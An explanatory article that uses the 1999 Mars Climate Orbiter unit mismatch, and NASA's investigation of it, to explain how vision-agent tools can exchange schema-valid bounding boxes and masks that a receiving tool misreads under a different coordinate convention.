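# The Mars Climate Orbiter unit mismatch as a precedent for valid but wrong tool outputs in vision agents

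## What a type check tests and what it leaves out

In September 1999, NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter after one program reported the impulse of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds. Impulse is force multiplied by the time it acts. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the second program's impulse values were too small by that factor.

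Mixing up two units is an ordinary mistake, and people cite the Mars Climate Orbiter's mainly because nobody caught it in time. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999), published the week after the loss, NASA's Edward Weiler said "The problem here was not the error" and blamed NASA's systems engineering and the checks that should have detected it. *Mars Missions Failure Report Assortment* (2019) also lists faulty verification and a short-staffed navigation team alongside the unit error. The figures were ordinary numbers, so a program that tests only whether a value is a number would accept them.

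Vision agents can fail in a similar way. In these systems, a language model chooses and chains image tools, such as object detectors and segmenters, to complete a task. The tools exchange image coordinates, which can pass every automatic check even when the receiving tool interprets them differently from the tool that produced them.

### One request and three tools

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a street and asks a vision agent to change the parked car's color to blue. The agent's language model does this by calling tools, which are programs with named inputs and outputs.

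1. A detector takes the photograph and the word "car", and returns a bounding box: a rectangle around the object, usually in the form of four numbers.
2. A segmenter takes the photograph and the box, and returns a mask: an array that gives each pixel of the image a value, often 0 or 1, to mark a region. Here the pixels of the car get a 1 and everything else gets a 0.
3. An editor takes the photograph and the mask, and recolours the pixels that have a 1.

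This chain is short by the field's standards. *Model Context Protocol for Vision Systems* (Tiwari, Bhalla and Prasad, 2025), an audit of 91 publicly registered vision servers, reports that a typical workflow uses three to five tools per task.

AI agents often discover and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Its latest version dates from July 28, 2026. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires each tool to have an input schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and data types that a message must have. An output schema is optional. If a tool has one, the server that runs the tool must return results that conform to it. The client, on the agent's side, "should" check that they do, which in technical standards is a recommendation,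 not a requirement.

### What a schema can test

The detector's answer might look like this in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "label": "car",
  "box": [200, 350, 600, 800]
}
```

MCP schemas use a language called JSON Schema. Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2022), in *JSON Schema Validation*, define the tests available in the version that MCP takes by default. Four of them matter for a box:

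- Field names. The keyword `required` lists the fields that must be present, so a message without `box` fails.
- Data types. The keyword `type` can demand a string for the label and whole numbers for the box. A value of `"350"`, in quotation marks, fails.
- Array length. With `minItems` and `maxItems` both set to 4, a box with three numbers fails, and so does a box with five.
- Numeric range. With a `minimum` of 0 and a `maximum` of 1000, a coordinate of −20 or 1400 fails.

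The message above passes all four. It is schema-valid, which means it has the fields and types the schema requires, whatever the values mean.

The meaning of the values depends on a convention, which is the rule for interpreting a value, such as its unit, origin, axis order or purpose. For boxes and masks, the coordinate convention ties numbers to places in an image. It covers the origin, the axis order, the scale and the version of the image to which the numbers refer. Google's Gemini models, for example, return boxes of the shape shown here. Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* gives the order as top, left, bottom, right, with the origin at the top left corner and coordinates from 0 to 1000 whatever the size of the image. To get pixels, a program has to multiply each coordinate by the image's height or width and divide by 1000. Google Cloud's sample code does this, but it declares the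 box as a plain list of integers.

If a photograph is 2,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, and the segmenter reads the four numbers as pixels with the horizontal value first, the two readings in pixels are as follows.

| Reading of [200, 350, 600, 800] | Left | Top | Right | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: scale of 0 to 1000, vertical value first | 700 | 200 | 1600 | 600 |
| Segmenter: pixels, horizontal value first | 200 | 350 | 600 | 800 |

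The rectangles do not touch, but both lie inside the photograph, with the right edge to the right of the left edge and the bottom below the top. Sample code from Google (2024) checks slightly more than types. It rejects a box with a missing or negative coordinate, or with a right edge that is not beyond the left one. This box would pass under either reading. The segmenter then returns a neat mask of whatever is in the wrong rectangle, perhaps a shop door, and the editor paints the door blue.

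A schema check cannot determine a box's scale, axis order or image version from its numbers. If the agent crops 300 pixels off the left side of the photograph after the detector has run, the box is still in pixel coordinates but is 300 pixels too far to the right in the cropped image.

An output's role, or what it is for, is even harder to check because the coordinates don't record it. A mask may mark an object, a salient region (the part of a picture that draws the eye) or the area to edit. In the street photograph, the salient region might be a cyclist in a yellow jacket. A mask of the cyclist has the same dimensions as a mask of the car, and both contain only zeros and ones. Tiwari and colleagues found that MCP schemas provided no way to distinguish such outputs when both were in a field called `mask`, so an agent needed outside knowledge to choose correctly.

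The limit is partly by design. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for a future internet standard, describes a schema as a grammar, a set of rules that determines which messages belong. Under the draft, a validation keyword must not accept or reject a message because of "third factors", meaning anything besides the schema and the message itself. The photograph is a third factor, since its width, the objects in it and the crops the agent has made are all outside the message. The draft allows that someone might build a separate scheme to consult outside data, but treats that scheme as out of scope.

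JSON Schema can record what a value means in places such as a field's `description`, but validation ignores that text. In the MCP specification's example of an output schema, a weather tool's temperature field has the type "number" and the description "Temperature in celsius". Elsewhere on the same page, a different weather tool reports New York at 72°F. If the first tool returned that reading as 72, the message would pass validation, but anyone relying on the description would read it as 72°C.

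The other is `format`, a keyword for marking a string as, say, a date, an email address or a web address. Wright and colleagues introduce it by conceding that structural validation alone "may be insufficient" for an application to use certain values correctly. But all the formats they define apply to strings, and none covers physical units or image coordinates. A schema's author may define a new format, but can't count on the other party's software to support it unless the two have agreed on it.

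Schemas can still catch some misreadings. If a convention runs from 0 to 1, a `maximum` of 1 rejects a pixel coordinate of 350. A range test does not help when the plausible values under two conventions overlap, as they do in the table above. A schema can also require a field that names the coordinate system and list the permitted names. The validator (a program that tests whether an output meets stated rules while the pipeline runs) can then confirm that the label is present, but not that the detector's coordinates use the system it names.

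### Malformed, inaccurate and misread outputs

A blue shop door could come from several faults, and they call for different repairs.

An output is malformed if it breaks the schema, for example by giving three numbers where there should be four or by omitting a field. Validators catch this, and developers can now prevent much of it. Google's *Structured outputs*, for instance, describes how to make Gemini's replies follow a given JSON Schema. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends schemas for messages between agents too, warning that if agents pass each other free text, the ways to fail are "essentially unconstrained". Its example is an insurance claim with separate fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. This is an improvement on free text, but the amount has no currency, so a schema check on those fields would pass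 a claim in yen to an agent that assesses claims in dollars.

An output is inaccurate if it has the right form and follows the agreed convention but gets the image wrong. For example, a detector meant to box a car might box the van next to it, or cut off the car's bonnet. Fixing such errors requires a better detector. Researchers score them with intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

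In the remaining case, the output is accurate but the receiver reads it under the wrong convention. The detector has found the car, and the segmenter has correctly segmented what lies inside the rectangle it worked from. An engineer who tests either tool alone, with inputs in that tool's own convention, will find nothing wrong, because the fault exists only in the connection between them. The failure may well be silent, meaning that the pipeline runs to the end and produces a wrong result without an error message.

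Research on tool-using agents often sorts errors differently, so a finding about "schema-valid" mistakes may not be about misread conventions. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) separates calls that break the schema, valid calls that fail when the tool runs (because a file does not exist, for example), and valid calls that do not suit the task, such as choosing the wrong tool or repeating a pointless query. The paper calls the last group "semantic misuse". In its pilot, schemas reduced calls that broke the schema but did not reduce semantic misuse. This fits the argument so far but supports it only weakly, because the pilot ran one very small model, with half a billion parameters, and it completed none of the tasks under any condition.

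Other experiments introduce the error deliberately. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) intercepts an agent's first tool call and swaps one argument for a "wrong but schema-valid" value, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days off. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) has tools return plausible wrong answers with no error signal. Both set-ups show how easily a valid message can contain a wrong value. But a swapped value like Manchester is wrong under any convention, whereas the detector's four numbers are right under one convention and wrong under another.

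*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) reports a closer parallel from spaceflight. It had language-model agents write code for GTOC 12, a spacecraft trajectory design problem, and identified inconsistent units and coordinate systems as the most critical and pervasive source of error. In one example, the code passes a distance in astronomical units to a routine that takes kilometres, and the routine fails to find a path. The model often responds by widening the launch window, which does not help. The agents made these mistakes in their own code, so they are not cases of one tool misinterpreting another's output. The routine's failure was also visible, although the model still misdiagnosed it.

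### Who has drawn the comparison

Practitioners have already applied the lesson of the orbiter's loss to software interfaces and, in at least one case, to AI agents. In *NASA's $125M Unit Error*, Simpson uses the loss to argue that programmers should put units in the names of data fields. tianpan.co's *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units* applies the argument to tool calls. In its leading example, an agent refunds a customer $42 by sending the number 4200, which is correct if the payment system counts in cents but gives the customer $4,200 if it counts in dollars. The schema requires only a number, so it accepts 4200 in both cases. According to the post, a range limit rarely helps because refunds of 500 cents and 500 dollars are both routine.

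The post also says that language models make this mistake "by default" because their training text contains many examples of both conventions. It gives no measurements to support this, so its argument is more useful for explaining how the error gets past a schema than for estimating how often it happens.

Tiwari and colleagues describe the corresponding fault in vision systems, which they call "semantically mismatched but schema-valid outputs", but they do not mention the spacecraft. Applying the precedent to boxes and masks therefore goes a step beyond their work. In one respect, the vision case is closer to the orbiter's failure than the refund case is. In the refund case, the language model writes the number itself and has to guess the unit. In the street photograph, a detector computes the box and a segmenter takes it as input, much as one program's thruster figures went into another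 program's calculation.

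## How Mars Climate Orbiter was lost

The program that produced the thruster figures and the program that used them belonged to different organisations. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built Mars Climate Orbiter and, after launch, monitored its health and sent it commands. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission and calculated the spacecraft's position and course. The fullest account of their exchanges is NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). The Board wrote it in under four weeks because the same teams were about to land a second spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander, on December 3.

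The orbiter left Earth on December 11, 1998. NASA wanted it to study the Martian weather and relay radio signals from the lander. On reaching Mars, it was to fire its main engine for 16 minutes and slow into an orbit of 13 to 14 hours. It would then aerobrake, dipping repeatedly into the top of the atmosphere so that drag would shorten the orbit to about two hours. The plan depended on passing Mars at the right height, since the thicker air further down would destroy the spacecraft.

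### From the thrusters to the navigators

Navigators have to account for every push a spacecraft receives, even very small ones. On the orbiter, some small pushes came from routine use of its reaction wheels, and the data about those pushes reached JPL in five steps.

1. Reaction wheels store momentum. These are flywheels inside the spacecraft. Sunlight pressing on the solar array tends to turn the craft, and the wheels hold it steady by changing speed, which stores the angular momentum that the sunlight adds.
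2. Thrusters remove the momentum. The wheels work properly only within a certain range of speeds, so from time to time small thrusters fire to bring them back into it. NASA called this Angular Momentum Desaturation, or AMD. Because of where the thrusters sat, they also pushed the craft slightly off its path, as the space writer James Oberg explains in The Space Review's *The dark side of space disaster theories*.
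3. The spacecraft radios data about the firing to Earth.
4. A ground program called SM_FORCES, short for "small forces", processes the data and writes the thrusters' impulse to a file, the AMD file.
5. JPL's navigators use the file to model how the firing changed the spacecraft's velocity, and so its trajectory.

The fault was in the fourth step. The mission's interface specification, a document that fixes the format and meaning of data passed between two programs, required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-force seconds. The navigators were following the specification when they took the figures to be newton-seconds. In the street photograph, by contrast, the detector and segmenter each follow their own convention, and no document covers both.

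The spacecraft itself did not make the mistake. Its onboard software did the same calculation in metric units and got it right.

NASA's Board traced the wrong unit to the SM_FORCES code but said little about how the unit got there. It found that the programmers needed more training, including in the use and importance of the specification. In its second report (NASA, 2000), the Board added that some members of the development team were new and inexperienced and that the team lacked specialists to mentor them. It called this inexperience a key factor in the error.

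In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson complains that several accident investigations blamed software without looking closely at how it was developed. To fill part of that gap, she cites an account by the orbiter's developers, who say the thrusters' manufacturer supplied the equations for the calculation in English units.

The developers' account also helps explain why testing missed the error. Someone calculated the expected results for acceptance testing by hand, and the calculation contained the same mistake as the program, so the wrong results matched. Leveson infers that the testers did not use the interface specification. An end-to-end test, in which engineers used the file to compute a trajectory and compared it with a known one, would have had a better chance of exposing the error. The Board found no sign that anyone had completed such a test.

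### The effect of a single firing

We can work out the size of the error for one firing from the change in velocity, which is impulse divided by mass. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kg at launch. As an illustration, suppose a firing delivers an impulse of 1 pound-force second (lbf·s).

```
True effect:          1 lbf·s = 4.45 N·s
                      4.45 / 629 = 0.0071 m/s = 7.1 mm/s

As the file was read: 1 N·s
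                      1 / 629 = 0.0016 m/s = 1.6 mm/s

Missing from model:   5.5 mm/s
```

The navigation software therefore modelled less than a quarter of the real push. This ratio is the same for a firing of any size and does not change as the spacecraft burns fuel and gets lighter.

Even a small velocity error, such as the missing 5.5 millimetres per second, matters because there is no friction in space to reduce it. Ignoring gravity, it would put a spacecraft about 470 metres from its predicted position after a day and 47 kilometres away after 100 days. The orbiter's actual error built up less simply, because the navigators removed some of it as they revised their estimate from tracking data, and because the error from each firing had a different amount of time to grow.

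### Ten to fourteen times too many firings

The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because the spacecraft had a solar array on only one side. Sunlight pushing on the array kept turning the spacecraft in the same direction, so its wheels built up momentum much faster than those of Mars Global Surveyor, which JPL's navigators were already flying. Mars Global Surveyor had arrays on both sides, so the pressure of sunlight on them roughly balanced.

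To counter this, the designers planned to flip the orbiter 180 degrees once a day, so that sunlight would undo the turning effect built up before the flip. Engineers nicknamed this "barbecue" mode. Later studies concluded that the spacecraft did not need it, and the project dropped it. That may have been reasonable for the wheels, since more thruster firings could remove their extra momentum. But according to NASA's Board, nobody told the navigators about the decision or how it would affect the trajectory.

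The Board treats the frequent firings and the wrong unit as acting together, and a rough calculation suggests why. The orbiter reached Mars about 170 kilometres lower than planned. If that shortfall had been proportional to the number of firings, the expected number would have left the spacecraft only 12 to 17 kilometres too low, which it could easily have survived. The assumption is crude because the timing and direction of the firings also mattered. Still, the same unit error on a spacecraft with balanced solar arrays would quite possibly have gone unnoticed and done no serious harm.

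### Why the navigators could not pin it down

For the first four months of the flight, JPL did not use the AMD files to calculate the trajectory because the files had several format errors and specified the spacecraft's orientation incorrectly. Instead, the navigators used emails from Lockheed Martin telling them when a firing was taking place, and estimated the effect themselves.

The repairs took until April 1999. The files were then correctly formatted, but they still contained the wrong unit.

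Although no program stopped or reported a fault, the navigators noticed within about a week that the files seemed to understate how much the thruster firings were disturbing the trajectory. This was more than five months before the spacecraft reached Mars, but they did not find the cause.

NASA's Board thought that the earlier format errors had kept the navigators from investigating sooner. Leveson argues that the project should have taken those errors as a warning to distrust the software that produced the files, but instead relied on the repaired version without extra manual checks or alternative calculations.

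The geometry of the flight was a harder problem. Navigators measure a distant spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, the change in frequency caused by motion towards or away from the receiver. A push at right angles to the line of sight between Earth and the spacecraft has no direct effect on the signal. If the missing 5.5 mm/s in the example above lay along the line of sight, Doppler tracking would detect all of it. At 80 degrees to that line, it would detect less than 1 mm/s.

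Most of the thrust from the orbiter's AMD firings was perpendicular to the line of sight. The navigators depended on a thruster model, which used the AMD file, to estimate the effect of the firings in that direction. The wrong figures therefore went into the part of the calculation that direct measurement could correct least. The main thrust was also perpendicular to the spacecraft's flight path, and it brought the orbiter closer to Mars than the navigators estimated.

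The navigators did have other evidence. As the orbiter approached Mars, they calculated its trajectory from Doppler data alone, from range data (the distance to the spacecraft) alone, and from both together. The Doppler-only solutions consistently put the spacecraft closer to the planet. The navigators had also noticed that the Doppler signal from each firing didn't match the one they expected. Neither discrepancy was large or clear enough to identify a factor of 4.45, and the team never resolved them.

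The most useful evidence came from the spacecraft's onboard software, which routinely calculated the velocity change from each firing in the correct units. The spacecraft transmitted the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. The Board said that an early comparison between those figures and the tracking data might have revealed the problem. According to its second report, from NASA, the navigation team also could not receive telemetry from the ground system for almost six months.

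JPL could have added another kind of measurement by tracking Mars Climate Orbiter at nearly the same time as a spacecraft already in orbit around Mars, which gives navigators a position relative to the planet. The plans for Mars Polar Lander included this method, but it was not yet working when Mars Climate Orbiter arrived. The Board considered it risky to rely on tracking a single spacecraft from Earth, because small disturbances could build up unobserved over a long flight, as they did here.

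### A small team and an informal process

The navigators had little time to follow up these clues. Their office was running three Mars missions at once, and shortly before arrival the orbiter had one dedicated navigator, plus the navigation team leader. The operations navigators had joined shortly before launch. They had not attended the spacecraft's main design reviews or helped test the ground software, and they assumed the new orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor.

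Members of the orbiter's team discussed conflicts in the data by email. JPL had a formal procedure for such cases, the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly (ISA) report, which would have created a record that someone had to close. NASA's Board found that some of the team did not recognise what the procedure was for. According to the second report, nobody filed an ISA report for the problems with the AMD software.

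Lockheed Martin's spacecraft engineers in Denver did not understand what was worrying the navigators at JPL. This mattered because JPL could see that the modelled pushes were too weak, but Lockheed Martin had the program that calculated them.

### The last eight days

On September 8, 1999, the navigators computed the orbiter's fourth trajectory correction manoeuvre, an engine firing that adjusts a spacecraft's course. The manoeuvre took place on September 15 and aimed to bring the orbiter to its closest approach, 226 kilometres above Mars, soon after the main engine burn started. Estimates of that altitude then began to fall.

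| Time | Altitude of closest approach | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 8 | 226 km | Target for the fourth correction |
| September 15 to 23 | 150–170 km | Navigators' estimates after the correction |
| About an hour before the burn | 110 km | Lowest estimate, from tracking near Mars |
| After the loss | 57 km | Reconstruction with the correct units |

The project's engineers considered 80 kilometres the lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive. According to NASA's Board, the navigators' estimates before the burn were all above that limit, but each was lower than the one before.

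The improvement in the final day came from Mars's increasing pull on the spacecraft, which changed its speed in a way that depended on how close it was going to pass. The change showed up in the tracking data, which the navigators finished processing about an hour before the burn.

SpaceDaily's *Was Danger To Mars Probe Ignored* (1999), citing Aviation Week and an anonymous engineer, gives a more damning version. It reports that data showing a lethal altitude of 57 kilometres existed six to eight hours before the burn, but that processing and a shift change delayed the news until the last hour. The Board gives 57 kilometres only as a calculation made after the loss. The Board's version is probably safer, since it questioned the navigators directly and had more time than the press.

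SpaceDaily also reports that calculations from September 18 to 21 gave an altitude of 150 to 180 kilometres, with an apparent error of about 10 kilometres. If the actual altitude was 57 kilometres, the real error was between 93 and 123 kilometres. An error margin is unreliable when the model behind it has a systematic fault. The anonymous engineer suspected that JPL's margin was based more on the accuracy of its past missions than on the data.

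The main engine started at 09:00:46 UTC on September 23. JPL's *NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter Believed to be Lost* (1999) reports that all the information from the spacecraft had looked normal until then. Controllers expected to lose the signal when the orbiter passed behind Mars, but they lost it 49 seconds early, at 09:04:52. The signal should have returned after 21 minutes. Controllers searched until September 25 without success. The orbiter had either broken up in the atmosphere or passed through it and gone back into orbit around the Sun.

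### The correction that nobody made

The mission plan allowed for a fifth correction manoeuvre, and the orbiter might have survived if the team had performed it. The team seems to have had two chances to do so.

The first chance for an extra manoeuvre was on September 20, three days before arrival. Project managers decided against it on September 19, according to the Aviation Week account that SpaceDaily quotes. They worried that it might put the spacecraft into "safe mode", a protective state that could have kept it from making the main burn on time. They also thought they had enough margin, since the altitude estimates were at least 150 kilometres and the same account put the survivable minimum at 85 to 98.

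The manoeuvre under discussion would have raised the closest approach by about 40 kilometres, from the reconstructed 57 to about 97. That is above the Board's limit of 80 but near the top of the range in the press account, so the orbiter would probably have survived, though with little margin.

The second occasion was just before the burn, when the estimate had fallen to 110 kilometres. Members of the team discussed an emergency correction but did not carry it out. NASA's Board gives several reasons:

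- The team had not completed the analysis, tests and procedures for a fifth correction, so it was not ready to perform one.
- The sequence of commands for entering orbit had already taken priority on board. It left no time to send a new manoeuvre, execute it and check the result.
- A different orbit might have lengthened the aerobraking phase, and Mars Polar Lander would soon need the orbiter as a relay.
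- Neither the navigators nor the spacecraft team fully understood how much depended on the correction.

The project had no agreed criteria for when to use the manoeuvre, so those deciding had very little time to weigh a possible danger against a definite disruption. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for the agency's staff, criticises them for basing the decision on the timeline instead of assessing the risk. The Board's second report adds that the decision did not adequately involve the mission's scientists, who knew the most about Mars.

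### One root cause and eight contributing causes

NASA's Board named a single root cause: the failure to use metric units in the code of SM_FORCES. It also listed eight contributing causes.

1. The navigators' model of the spacecraft's velocity changes was wrong, and nobody detected the fault.
2. The navigation team was unfamiliar with the spacecraft.
3. The team did not perform the fifth correction manoeuvre.
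4. Systems engineering did not handle the transition from development to operations adequately.
5. Communication between parts of the project was poor.
6. The navigation team had too few people.
7. Training was inadequate.
8. Verification and validation did not adequately cover ground software.

The distinction between the two kinds of cause comes from NASA's procedures, which define a root cause as "the first causal action or failure to act" that someone could have controlled systematically. This definition favours the earliest cause, however many later chances there were to correct it. The choice of root cause is debatable even under this definition, because the programmers' lack of training came before the code they wrote, and NASA could have controlled that too.

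Edward Weiler emphasized the contributing causes, seeing the problem as the failure of NASA's checks rather than the error itself. Other officials agreed. The 2009 case study quotes Thomas Gavin of JPL, who thought it was "unfair to rely on any one person". In the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, Carl Pilcher, NASA's science director for solar system exploration, described the loss as a systematic failure to catch an error and declined to call it a failure of Lockheed Martin.

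The way that NASA eventually found the error supports them. On September 27, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the velocity changes. By September 29 they had the factor of 4.45. The evidence had been available for months, and once the two groups worked on it together they needed about two days. (They were of course looking much harder by then.)

### How far management was to blame

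Oberg accepts the unit error as the immediate cause but thinks blaming it was convenient for NASA. In The Space Review, he argues that the deeper cause was a management philosophy that assumed people would make no mistakes and therefore eliminated double-checks. He also says managers would not act on the navigators' concerns until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course".

This last claim is the hardest to settle. NASA's Board wrote that the navigators had not communicated their concerns effectively to the spacecraft team or to project management, which puts at least part of the blame on the navigators. Oberg blames the people who should have listened. ABC News reported, and SpaceDaily repeated, a rumour at JPL, with no named source, that the head of the navigation team had personally warned Gavin that the spacecraft needed a course change. Gavin flatly denied it and said that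 such a warning would have made him call a meeting at once.

If managers did ask for proof, the navigators could not have given it. Tracking showed too little of the sideways thrust, and the model that should have supplied the rest was wrong. Asking for an explanation of the discrepancy would have been more useful, because it would have led to the file.

The Board moved closer to Oberg's position in its second report. NASA's policy at the time, "Faster, Better, Cheaper", aimed to do more with less money. The Board found that the Mars program had agreed to large cuts in funding and staff without adding the discipline to offset the risk, and that project managers concentrated on cost and schedule. It also found that people hesitated when asked who the mission manager was, and that the project's leaders had not given workers the sense of authority that would have led them to raise and pursue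 problems.

Nextgov's *Lockheed takes blame for mishaps* (2000) describes a hearing where James Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman, said of the two lost missions that he "was left to wonder who was managing them". Participants faulted both NASA and Lockheed Martin. Assessments of the losses had pointed to a lack of funding, but Sensenbrenner said that more money or people alone would not fix NASA's management problems.

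Leveson traces the loss further back, to complacency. JPL had navigated between planets successfully for 30 years, and the Board found a widespread belief that orbiting Mars was routine. In Leveson's view, complacency explains most of the other failures in the five spacecraft accidents studied, from thin staffing to weak reviews. Leveson also argues that accidents involving software usually happen when components work as specified but interact badly. The orbiter fits that description less well than Leveson suggests, because SM_FORCES ran without crashing and did what its programmers wrote but did not meet its interface specification.

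### Whether JPL specified the unit

That conclusion depends on the specification having named a unit, but Leveson reports that Oberg, in an article for IEEE Spectrum, claimed JPL had never specified which units to use. In the first days after NASA announced the error, the Los Angeles Times reported that it was not clear whether Lockheed Martin's contract set a system of measurement. But Noel Hinners, a vice president of the company, said the normal practice was to use metric units and specify them.

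The later evidence goes against Oberg's claim. NASA's Board states repeatedly that the interface specification required newton-seconds. In an account Leveson quotes, the developers also say that it required metric units, though they had every reason to say otherwise if they could.

In The Space Review, Oberg makes a narrower claim, that the thruster data was in the wrong units "but was not labeled so explicitly". His article is unreliable on some technical details. It puts the error at a factor of about three and the spacecraft a few hundred kilometres too low, while the Board gives 4.45 and about 170 kilometres. But his claim about labelling is compatible with the Board's findings, which say the unit was set in the specification and do not mention a label in the file. If there was none, a navigator who opened the AMD file would have seen only numbers, and would have had to trust that the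 program had followed the specification.

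## Coordinate and role conventions in boxes and masks

To use a figure from the orbiter's thruster file, a navigator needed only one fact that the figure did not supply, its unit. By contrast, the four numbers of a bounding box do not show their scale, their axis order, which version of the image they refer to, or whether the last two are a corner or a size. Three common layouts, two axis orders and three common scales give 18 ways to read the same four numbers, even before anyone resizes or crops the image.

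### How four numbers describe a rectangle

Torchvision, the image library of the machine-learning framework PyTorch, supports the three usual layouts for upright boxes. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.tv_tensors._bounding_boxes* defines them in version 0.23:

- `XYXY`: the top left corner, then the bottom right corner.
- `XYWH`: the top left corner, then the width and height.
- `CXCYWH`: the centre, then the width and height.

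A box 480 pixels wide and 540 pixels high, with its top left corner at (480, 270), is written as (480, 270, 960, 810) in `XYXY`, (480, 270, 480, 540) in `XYWH` and (720, 540, 480, 540) in `CXCYWH`.

The abbreviations can mislead. *tlc.core.data_formats.bounding_boxes*, from 3LC, which makes a tool for managing training data, describes a general `XYWH` class that does not specify whether x and y mark the corner or the centre, or whether w and h are full or half lengths. Its subclasses specify both.

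A receiver that reads a box's top-left corner as its centre shifts the box up by half its height and left by half its width. The shifted box covers a quarter of the true one, so the IoU is 0.25 / 1.75, or about 0.14, whatever the box's width and height.

Coordinates can also differ in scale. They may be in pixels, in fractions of the image from 0 to 1, or in thousandths from 0 to 1000. Fractions and thousandths stay correct when someone shrinks the whole image, because a car a quarter of the way across is still a quarter of the way across. Pixel coordinates change with the image's size, so they depend on which copy of the image the tool received.

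Axis order varies because geometry puts the horizontal coordinate first, while an image stored as an array has rows first, and so the vertical position. One program can use both orders. Version 0.29.0 of supervision, Roboflow's Python library for handling detections, stores boxes as `[x1, y1, x2, y2]` but masks as arrays with height before width. A code sample in its documentation reads an image's size as width and height, then passes it to a detector's post-processing step as height and width. Ultralytics, which develops the YOLO detectors, also stores an image's original shape with height first.

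A program that converts fractions to pixels might mix up the width and the height. In a photograph 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, an edge three-quarters of the way down would then end up at 1440, below the bottom of the picture, and a range check would catch it. In a square photograph, the bug would have no effect.

### What Gemini, Qwen and the libraries use

Gemini's boxes put the vertical coordinate first and use a scale of 0 to 1000, as the detector in the street photograph example did. Google's current developer guide, *Image understanding*, still uses this convention in its code samples for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

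Alibaba's Qwen vision-language models have changed their coordinate convention between versions. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding*, Qwen2.5-VL gives coordinates in pixels of the scaled image, which is the copy the model sees after preprocessing. Qwen3-VL and the Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 series give relative coordinates from 0 to 999. Alibaba Cloud announced the change as part of "much better spatial understanding" in Qwen3-VL.

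The best evidence on axis order is *FindIt* (2026), a benchmark of how well general-purpose models locate objects. It found that Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 all put the horizontal coordinate first. Alibaba Cloud directs users of Qwen3.6 and 3.7 to the same drawing script as users of Qwen3-VL, so these newer models presumably use the same order.

| Model | Order of the numbers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
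| Gemini | top, left, bottom, right | 0 to 1000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | left, top, right, bottom | pixels of the scaled image |
| Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 | left, top, right, bottom | 0 to 999 |

Scaling coordinates to 999 instead of 1000 moves an edge by less than two pixels on an image 1920 pixels wide. But because the scales are so close, a range check cannot distinguish a Gemini box from a recent Qwen box, which lists its axes in the opposite order.

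Gemini's own outputs are not consistent either. PickNik's *Vision Language Model Prompting Best Practices*, a guide from a robotics software company, lists three conventions:

- Boxes put y first.
- The outlines of masks put x first.
- Points from Gemini Robotics-ER, a model for robots, put y first.

PickNik calls coordinate conventions "the single most common source of silently wrong results", because an answer with transposed coordinates still parses and looks plausible when drawn. PickNik gives no counts, but its engineers connect these models to robots professionally, so the remark deserves some weight.

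Code copied from Google's guide may not state the axis order of a box. The Python and Java samples give the order in the schema's `description` fields, but the samples for JavaScript and direct web requests omit these descriptions and declare the box only as an array of numbers or integers. The prompt in the guide's detection example specifies the order, but the prompt in its segmentation example doesn't. So a web request copied from the segmentation example doesn't state the order in the prompt or the schema, and the reply doesn't state it either. The developer has to know it from the guide, much as the orbiter's navigators had to know the unit from the interface specification.

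Google publishes its convention, but *FindIt* reports that most models' format details are undocumented, so users have to infer them by experiment. The benchmark's own scoring relies on assumptions about which models answered in pixels and which on a normalised scale. If the assumption is wrong for a model, that model's score is too low.

### One box and six misreadings

The photograph in this example is 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high. The car's true corners are (480, 270, 960, 810), and a tool with Gemini's convention reports them like this:

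```
top      270 / 1080 × 1000 = 250
left     480 / 1920 × 1000 = 250
bottom   810 / 1080 × 1000 = 750
right    960 / 1920 × 1000 = 500

box = [250, 250, 750, 500]
```

A segmenter that expects pixels with x first will look at a rectangle from 250 to 750 across and from 250 to 500 down. Its IoU with the true box is 0.19:

```
true area      480 × 540                       = 259,200
misread area   500 × 250                       = 125,000
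shared area    (750 − 480) × (500 − 270)       =  62,100

IoU            62,100 / (259,200 + 125,000 − 62,100) = 0.19
```

The table gives this result along with five other misreadings of the same car.

| What goes wrong | Left, top, right, bottom | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Thousandths, y first, read as pixels, x first | 250, 250, 750, 500 | 0.19 |
| Receiver rescales to pixels but reads x first | 480, 270, 1440, 540 | 0.33 |
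| Receiver reads y first but does not rescale | 250, 250, 500, 750 | 0.03 |
| Pixel corners read as corner plus size | 480, 270, 1440, 1080 | 0.33 |
| Corner plus size read as centre plus size | 240, 0, 720, 540 | 0.14 |
| Pixels of a smaller copy read as pixels of the original | 329, 182, 658, 546 | 0.15 |

For the smaller copy, the example assumes that Qwen2.5-VL may use at most 1,280 image tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. With that limit, Alibaba Cloud's sample code for estimating the scaled size shrinks the photograph to 1316 by 728 pixels.

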